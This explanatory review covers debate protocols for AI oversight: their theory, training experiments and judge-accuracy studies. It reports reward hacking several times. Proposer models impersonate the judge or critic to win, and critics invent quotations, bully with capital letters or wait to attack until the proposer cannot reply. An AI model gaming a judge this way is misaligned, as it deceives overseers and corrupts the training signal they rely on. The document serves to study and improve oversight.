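Another response is to remove the recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a protocol in which Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step that he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps in order, without guessing what an unwritten part of the argument would contain.

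The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In the example tree, the judge checks only one of the 625 leaves, but Alice has to write them all out and Bob has to read them.

For hard problems, the full argument may be far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts people can't follow. Suppose its solution takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. If Bob picks one step of the solution and Alice explains only that one, she writes about 2,000 steps in total. But this brings back obfuscation, because if neither debater knows which shortcut failed, Bob may need to see all of them explained.

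### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover, who makes and defends claims, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward in proportion to the probability he assigns to her answer.
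2. Alice declares whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This gives a probability for each subclaim and also implies one for the claim they support.
4. If the implied probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice declared, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
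5. Alice picks the subclaim on which Bob seems most wrong, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the implied probability.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes increase each round, so what happens near the human judgement counts most.

Suppose Alice is honest and her claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 0.3. She says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, she gains 0.5 before weighting. If they still imply 0.3, she gains nothing yet, but he must be wrong about at least one subclaim, and she moves to the one where his error is largest. Eventually Bob contradicts himself or the debate reaches a claim that the human judge decides.

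Now suppose Alice is lying. Her claim requires five subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can report this by giving the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.8. Alice picks a subclaim that a person can check and declares 0.8 too low. She gains 0.2 the four times in five that it is true and loses 0.8 the one time in five that it is false, so her average gain is zero. Declaring 0.8 too high would do no better, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false.

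The guarantees depend on stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P(\text{subclaim } i \text{ changes}) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where "changes" means a switch from the correct answer to the wrong one. If five true subclaims are all necessary, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, and $\rho$ is 5. If a majority is enough, it takes three errors, and $\rho$ is 5/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

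Stability prevents Bob from splitting a large error into tiny errors across the subclaims. In the honest example, he was wrong by 0.7 about the main claim. If $\rho$ is 2, he must be wrong by at least 0.35 about some subclaim. If $\rho$ is 100, an error of 0.007 on each subclaim could produce the same 0.7 error, and Alice would have only tiny errors to expose.

For a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results.

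- Completeness: an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her splits must be stable.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to $p/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. Here $p$ is the share of questions she answers correctly, and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation.

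An Alice who is right 80 percent of the time can therefore earn at most 80 percent of the honest reward, plus the margin. Soundness doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects fragile arguments, even true ones, because it can't distinguish a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one. This is safe, but it leaves much of Barnes and Christiano's problem unsolved. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem by changing the definition of stability to the one above.

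The theorem's guarantee has limits that matter for training. Its bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train one. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over questions. It also requires Bob to have adapted to Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

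### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by four of the six researchers, removes some of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, $\rho$, and wins immediately if $\rho$ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false one if Alice is lying. This makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

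Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. In the tree with five subclaims and four levels, suppose a majority is enough at each split. If Alice lies about a claim and declares all five subclaims true, at least three must be false. Bob then has at least a $0.6^4$ chance, or about 13 percent, of staying on a false claim through all four levels and catching her. If all five subclaims are necessary, his guaranteed chance is one in 625, no better than guessing.

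Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of long arguments in which every step must hold. Solving it requires a more robust argument for the same conclusion or another way to check the steps. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify.

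### An attempt to train prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate with real language models. Both players started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They debated whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, using passages of several thousand words from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as the oracle in place of a human judge, checking claims several times and taking a majority vote.

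Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. Each iteration updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's verdict of 0 or 1. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Every fifth iteration also updated the prover using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

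Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6, and its Brier score varied widely between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few positive spikes. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models showed the same lack of progress. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations.

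Guan and Hou conclude that the players converge to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The flat KL divergence doesn't fit the first description, because a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have moved away from its starting point and earned more reward. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The experiment shows a failure to learn rather than learned deception.

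They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models. The 3B and 8B runs give this some support, but both models are small and the runs were short. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had the passage. Completeness requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims and split claims in a stable way. These provers probably met neither condition, so their failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

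Guan and Hou used a strong model as the oracle, assuming it could stand in for a human reader, but found that the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Some of that noise probably came from subclaims too vague for any oracle to judge reliably. They also trained the estimator directly on the oracle's verdicts, whereas in the original protocol the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The debates were shallow and had no deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test resistance to obfuscation, the protocol's main purpose.

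The study does show that incentives that are good in theory aren't enough to make small models learn. Guan and Hou sensibly plan to start with leaves that a program can check, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then train both players together. They would leave deep trees with hidden flaws until last, when a noisy oracle or an unreliable estimator could no longer explain a failure.

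## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Guan and Hou trained very small models on a complicated game with few updates. Two years earlier, training had already improved models at a simpler kind of debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of Llama-3-8B argue about short stories from the same QuALITY dataset. One copy defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from the story.

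Each debater spoke twice, and the second speech could respond to the opponent's first. To collect preference pairs, Arnesen and colleagues picked one side as the target and sampled two speeches at each of its turns. The reward for each completed debate was the judge's confidence in the target's answer. The numbers below are invented.

```
SPEECH A: average 0.80
|-- second speech A1    judge's confidence 0.85
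|-- second speech A2    judge's confidence 0.75

SPEECH B: average 0.60
|-- second speech B1    judge's confidence 0.61
|-- second speech B2    judge's confidence 0.59
```

This tree yields three pairs: A over B, A1 over A2 and B1 over B2. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs, from 1,252 questions with a tree for each side.

Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of each gap, which ordinary DPO ignores, by turning it into a soft label:

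$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(7\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards of the two speeches. A gets a label of 0.80 against B, A1 gets 0.67 against A2, and B1 gets only 0.53 against B2. A tiny gap that arose by chance therefore has little effect on training. DACT, which set no minimum gap, could have treated B1 as a clear winner.

The fully trained debater won 67 percent of its debates against other checkpoints (versions saved during training), compared with 31 percent for the version that had only imitated example debates. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained version debated each other than when two copies of the imitation-only version did, even though training rewarded only persuading the judge and never used the correct answers.

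Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultants more convincing, raising the share of verdicts in their favour from 36 to 50 percent, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speeches had appeared in their first. The consultants' methods were also less likely to work on a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o.

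There was little sign that rebuttal helped. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent after reading speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side were as useful as those with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the evidence for both answers, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that opponents expose each other's errors.

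The 4-point gain also concerns the judge's choice between two assigned answers. A training signal is meant to improve the model's own answers, and this result doesn't show that training by debate does so.

### One model as proposer and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two roles. As Alice, the proposer, it solved a competition mathematics problem. As Bob, the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. In both roles it could reason privately first.

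The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It is a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training, and it solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below this and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. If $r$ is the share of votes for Alice, she receives $r$ and Bob receives $1-r$. Six votes out of eight would give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The system samples debates by a method that Kenton and colleagues call prefix-then-diverge:

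1. It picks at random which turn to train.
2. It generates the turns before that one, with a single sample for each, and keeps them as the prefix.
3. It samples several replies at the chosen turn and continues each to a verdict.
4. It updates the policy on these sibling replies only.

About half of each batch trains Alice and the rest trains Bob, and both update the same weights. Arnesen and colleagues split the conversation at every turn of the target side, which doubles the number of endings each time. Here every tree splits only once, which keeps the compute needed for longer debates manageable. The drawback is that each of Alice's sibling solutions gets only one critique, so a solution can score well because Bob's critique was poor.

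Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read Alice's solution without any critique. They also ran RLVR, with a program checking her answers, to estimate the best result possible with an accurate reward. The table shows the highest accuracy on validation problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 0.7263 |
| Debate | 0.7474 |
| RLVR | 0.7730 |

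Debate closes about 45 percent of the gap between the other two:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

The percentage is less certain than it looks because it pools three baseline runs and four debate runs but relies on only one RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.7585, debate would have closed about 66 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

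The 2-point difference is modest and matters less than what happened after the peak. The baseline's accuracy soon began to fall while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off near its highest point. A developer would need the correct answers to stop training the baseline at its peak, and with those answers could use RLVR instead.

### Measuring reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

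$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

The invented figures below show why this is more useful than the judge's accuracy. In each row, 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct.

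| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 14 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 41% | 0.12 |

Between the first row and the second, the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 69 to 96 percent, although Alice's answers are no better. The judge's accuracy is still 72 percent, but a judge that accepted every answer would score 70 percent. The coefficient falls sharply whichever player is fooling the judge.

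A falling coefficient doesn't prove hacking on its own, because as a policy improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler and harder for any judge to spot. In the baseline, though, Alice's accuracy also fell, and the transcripts show her winning with remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such remarks by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

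In one late solution, Alice counts the orders in which a secretary could type letters after lunch. The boss delivers nine letters during the day, the secretary always types the top letter on the pile, and letter 8 is done by lunchtime. Alice answers 128 because she assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. The correct answer is 704, since letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later in the afternoon. Her solution includes an imaginary review with the line "Bob can't find flaws", although the baseline has no Bob. The judge repeats her reasoning and rules in her favour.

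With a real Bob, Alice didn't develop this habit, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. In one debate, Alice based her answer on a supposed minimum for a sum. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the sum could never reach that value, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Bob invented a contradiction in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

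Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the baseline, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so Alice changed less per step. A baseline with the same low learning rate would make the comparison cleaner. But slower training alone doesn't explain why debate reached a higher peak. Debate's accuracy also levelled off after about 40 percent of the run and didn't then collapse as the baseline's did.

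### Giving the proposer a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve problems itself and had to rely on what the players told it. Without a critic, Alice quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critique slowed this, and adding Alice's rebuttal slowed it further. With all three turns, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and two turns.

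The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a similar result without any training, where removing the rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. An extra turn probably helps most when the judge is too weak to check a critique on its own.

The debates were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one, perhaps because Alice could correct false quotations before they did as much damage.

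### When the critic takes over

Bob's word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without it, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A word limit also prevents him from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless some rule restricts the players.

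The default prompt described Bob as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when the judge ruled against Alice. Despite this instruction, he often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. A prompt that openly asked for the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

The reward could also override a bad instruction. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, she did so at first, but sometimes failed to hide it. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she learned to ignore the prompt, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to that of a normally prompted Alice. Kenton and colleagues note that this is a mild test, because a prompt is probably easier to override than a dishonest habit from earlier training.

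In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob doesn't have to be honest, because the deployed model uses only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They admit that his critiques fell short of this ideal, since he often used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice.

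The argument holds only while correct answers still earn more than wrong ones. In the third row of the table above, Bob has made the judge's verdicts unreliable, but the judge still accepts 20 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Training compares Alice's solutions with their siblings, so it still weakly favours correct ones. Correct answers also have a small advantage in the second row, but Alice can gain far more by learning another way to fool the judge. Bob's tricks in the third row earn her no reward, so they don't give her a similar incentive to neglect correctness. But if Bob wins every time, all her solutions earn zero and she has nothing to learn from. The accuracy collapse without word limits fits this account.

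A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both players and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, on problems from the MATH dataset. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and by RLVR. Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in strong language, correct or not, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

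In a longer version of that game, with two turns for each player, the critic learned a better trick, which was to agree at first that the solution looked correct and then call it wrong in the last message, when the proposer could no longer respond. The judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The curves come from a single random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but they show that a proposer can learn from a judge whose verdicts are getting worse.

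Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to task difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions, and the other team had limited the length of Qwen's reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic that can already find most genuine errors has little left to learn except persuasion. The Gemini policy still had to learn to solve its problems and find mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models, judges and critique lengths.

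### Changes that did not help

Some simpler remedies for reward hacking failed in Kenton and colleagues' tests. In one, the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions, in the hope that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. Alice learned to fool this judge faster than it learned to fool the baseline judge, because the comparing judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that methods that build preference pairs by asking a judge to compare sibling replies directly may have the same problem.

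Another remedy required Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect following the format took effort away from the mathematics. Debates that could end in a draw, and debates with a critic that never learned, did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse.

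They also investigated why Bob stopped improving early. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers in two ways. In the first, he only had to say whether her answer was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, he was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict after reading his message. He improved slowly, even though the first test showed he could learn to recognise wrong answers.

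The main difficulty therefore seems to be getting the judge to accept a true statement. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to provide a clear signal, or may not revise its first judgment. The second reward is also harder to earn than the one in debate, because Bob has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. If the judge is the bottleneck, a better critic won't improve the training signal much unless the judge improves too.

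### Building the whole tree

In a 2026 study, the research group Arcadia Alignment built large debate trees without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions. These included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. Sonnet could solve each question on some attempts but not most.

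The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to answer yes or no to whether a solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the score. Arcadia then imitated training by best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ replies from the pool and keeps the one with the best score. If a pool has $N$ replies and the reply in question ranks $k$th from the bottom, selection picks it with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

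The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the reply, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the top reply has a 2 percent chance of being selected with one draw and an 18 percent chance with ten. Because the pool already exists, one can calculate the effect of any amount of selection on either player without generating more text.

As in the loan debate, selection works backwards through the tree. It first favours the most damaging critiques of each solution, then the solutions that score best against those critiques. The invented example below has two solutions, each with two critiques.

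| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average of critiques | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Y (correct) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, the proposer would choose X. If the critic always finds the most damaging critique, X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.60, so the proposer should choose Y. If the critic picks a critique at random, Y still scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. Even a random critic is therefore enough to correct the choice here, and a stronger critic does not change it further.

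Arcadia found roughly this pattern. When it selected the proposer directly on the judge's score, accuracy on the programming problems fell even though the judge accepted more solutions. With a critic, the judge accepted fewer solutions, but more of those it accepted were correct. Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles, but selecting stronger rebuttals brought no measurable further gain.

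The Lean proofs were an exception, because the rebuttal lowered accuracy on them. Giving the proposer extra thinking tokens, equal to the length of a full debate, worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on the other two tasks.

A stronger critic produced no measurable gain overall, but Arcadia acknowledges that the method couldn't detect a small one. As selection becomes stricter, the result depends on fewer critiques and gets noisier. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, mostly where it could find a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critiques identified no such input, and selecting them reduced accuracy.

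In the example above, selection would matter if good critiques were rare. Suppose only one critique in ten were as strong as critique 2. X would then average 0.83 and Y 0.69, and only a critic that searched for the strong critique would lead the proposer to the correct solution. But selection can also find a rare critique that is convincing but describes a fault Y doesn't have.

A critique can even succeed with the wrong evidence. One programming problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For the smallest star, with two points joined to a centre, the proposed formula gives 6. One of Arcadia's strong critiques correctly rejects the formula but gives the answer as 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one of the two points and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The judge's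 score for the solution still dropped to zero, which suggests that the judge accepted the critique's number without checking it.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's study separates two ways of using extra critiques. The first averages the judge's scores over all of them, which gives a more reliable estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism. The second keeps only the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. This suggests a small change to prefix-then-diverge sampling, which gives each solution a single critique. It could instead sample several critiques per solution and average the verdicts. Nobody has yet shown whether that would work as well in training.

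### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia's results suggest that an untrained critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after finding that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experiments put the proposer under different kinds of pressure.

Best-of-$n$ selection can only choose among solutions that the model already writes. Training changes the weights, so it can make a rare trick common and then build on it. A fixed critic and a fixed judge form a fixed scoring system, and with enough training the model may find its weaknesses. Arcadia's proposer never reaches that point. A critic that keeps learning can, in principle, respond to new tricks.

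Arcadia also selects separately for each question, whereas training reinforces habits that increase reward across thousands of questions. Impersonating the judge is one such habit, since it requires no knowledge of the problem. Kenton and colleagues found indirect evidence that tricks like this transfer easily. With RLVR, rewards were much higher on training problems than on new ones, but with a model judge the gap was smaller. They explain that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. Because Arcadia treats its 28 questions one at a time, its results can't show this kind of learning and may understate the need for a trained critic.

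The effect of training also depends on how much the critic has left to learn. Sonnet was already a capable critic in Arcadia's tests, and the extra turns brought accuracy on some tasks close to its ceiling, so a stronger critic could improve little. The Qwen critic was also capable from the start, and training mostly made it less honest. Gemini's critic had to get better at mathematics to find Alice's mistakes. It may have improved partly because Alice did, since both roles shared the same weights.

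The evidence therefore supports using a critic more strongly than it supports training one. Kenton and colleagues ran the fixed-critic test only as a preliminary experiment, and their trained Bob seems to have stopped improving after about a quarter of the run. A more informative test would be to save Bob at several points in training, then train a new Alice against each saved version and another against a Bob that continues to learn. If Alice starts to fool every saved Bob but not the one still learning, continuing to train the critic is worthwhile. If a Bob saved early in training is just as hard to fool, developers could avoid much of the instability and judge hacking that come with training the critic.

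All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, from reading questions to mathematics and code, so the researchers could tell that the judge's verdicts were getting worse and whether the proposer's answers were improving. Tasks that involve tact or moral judgement have no answer key. On those tasks, a critic that wins every debate would still be noticeable because its reward would be close to 1, but a proposer that had learned to fool the judge would look like one that was improving. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on these tasks and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not those that work on both.

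## When a weaker judge labels a debate correctly

A training run tests both how well a debate informs the judge and what the players learn from the judge's verdicts. Simpler experiments skip the training and test only the first. Researchers have the judge label an answer as correct or incorrect, with and without a finished debate transcript, and compare the labels with ground truth. If the transcript doesn't improve the labels, debate is unlikely to be a good source of reward. Training may fail even when the labels improve, because verdicts can get worse as the players learn to exploit the judge.

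The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. Another is consultancy, which resembles ordinary human feedback because the only case for an answer comes from the model that gives it. Researchers often assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were less accurate under this arrangement than under debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues consider assigned consultancy too weak a baseline because it forces a model to defend answers it would not give. They use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

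A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and false acceptances do more damage in training. Suppose that half of 100 answers are correct. Judge A accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, while judge B accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Each makes 15 mistakes. But if a developer trains a model to imitate the accepted answers, 10 of A's 55 examples are wrong, compared with 5 of B's 45.

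In reinforcement learning, both judges make a correct answer 70 percentage points more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. But if the wrong answers that A accepts have something in common, such as a confident tone, the policy can learn to produce more of them. It can't exploit false rejections in the same way, though they still do some harm, because a judge that rejects unfamiliar methods trains the policy to avoid them. *SLMJury* (2026) found both problems in small model judges. False acceptances made up 60 to 65 percent of the best three judges' errors, and some of the false rejections involved correct mathematics in unusual notation.

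### When the debaters know more than the judge

In the first results, from 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that when debaters could read the story and human judges couldn't, the judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between strong models also helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

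Some of the benefit probably came from the passages the debaters quoted, as in Arnesen and colleagues' later experiment on the same dataset. The advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images where the judge was simply a weaker model. Debate still did better than consultancy, but when no information was hidden from the judge, its results were mixed compared with having the judge answer directly. Accuracy could fall if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the players' general ability on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges' accuracy rose with their own ability but depended little on the debaters' ability. It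 remains unclear when a weaker judge will label a debate correctly, and *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines one form of this question.

### Five pairings on code and puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a serious problem with debates in which each side proposes its own answer. On a set of programming problems, when both of GPT-5's proposals were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after consultancy. Each debater answered the other's objections, and the judge concluded that one of them must be right.

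In the experiment that the same two researchers published with Goyal in May, the judge had only one answer to evaluate. A critic read the proposer's answer and decided whether to agree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it exactly. Nothing was hidden from the judge, but in each of the five pairings the debater could solve between 8.5 and 50 percentage points more of the problems on its own than the judge could.

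Elasky and colleagues measured the labels with macro-F1. For correct answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

where $a$ is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, $b$ is the number it rejects and $c$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts. The score for wrong answers swaps the roles, so it counts wrong answers the judge rejects as successes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70 percent. Its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

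The table shows how many percentage points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
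| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points because consultancy did better, so the gains are roughly 7 to 16 points. In the three pairings that gained, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the improvement that matters most for training. A good critique gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

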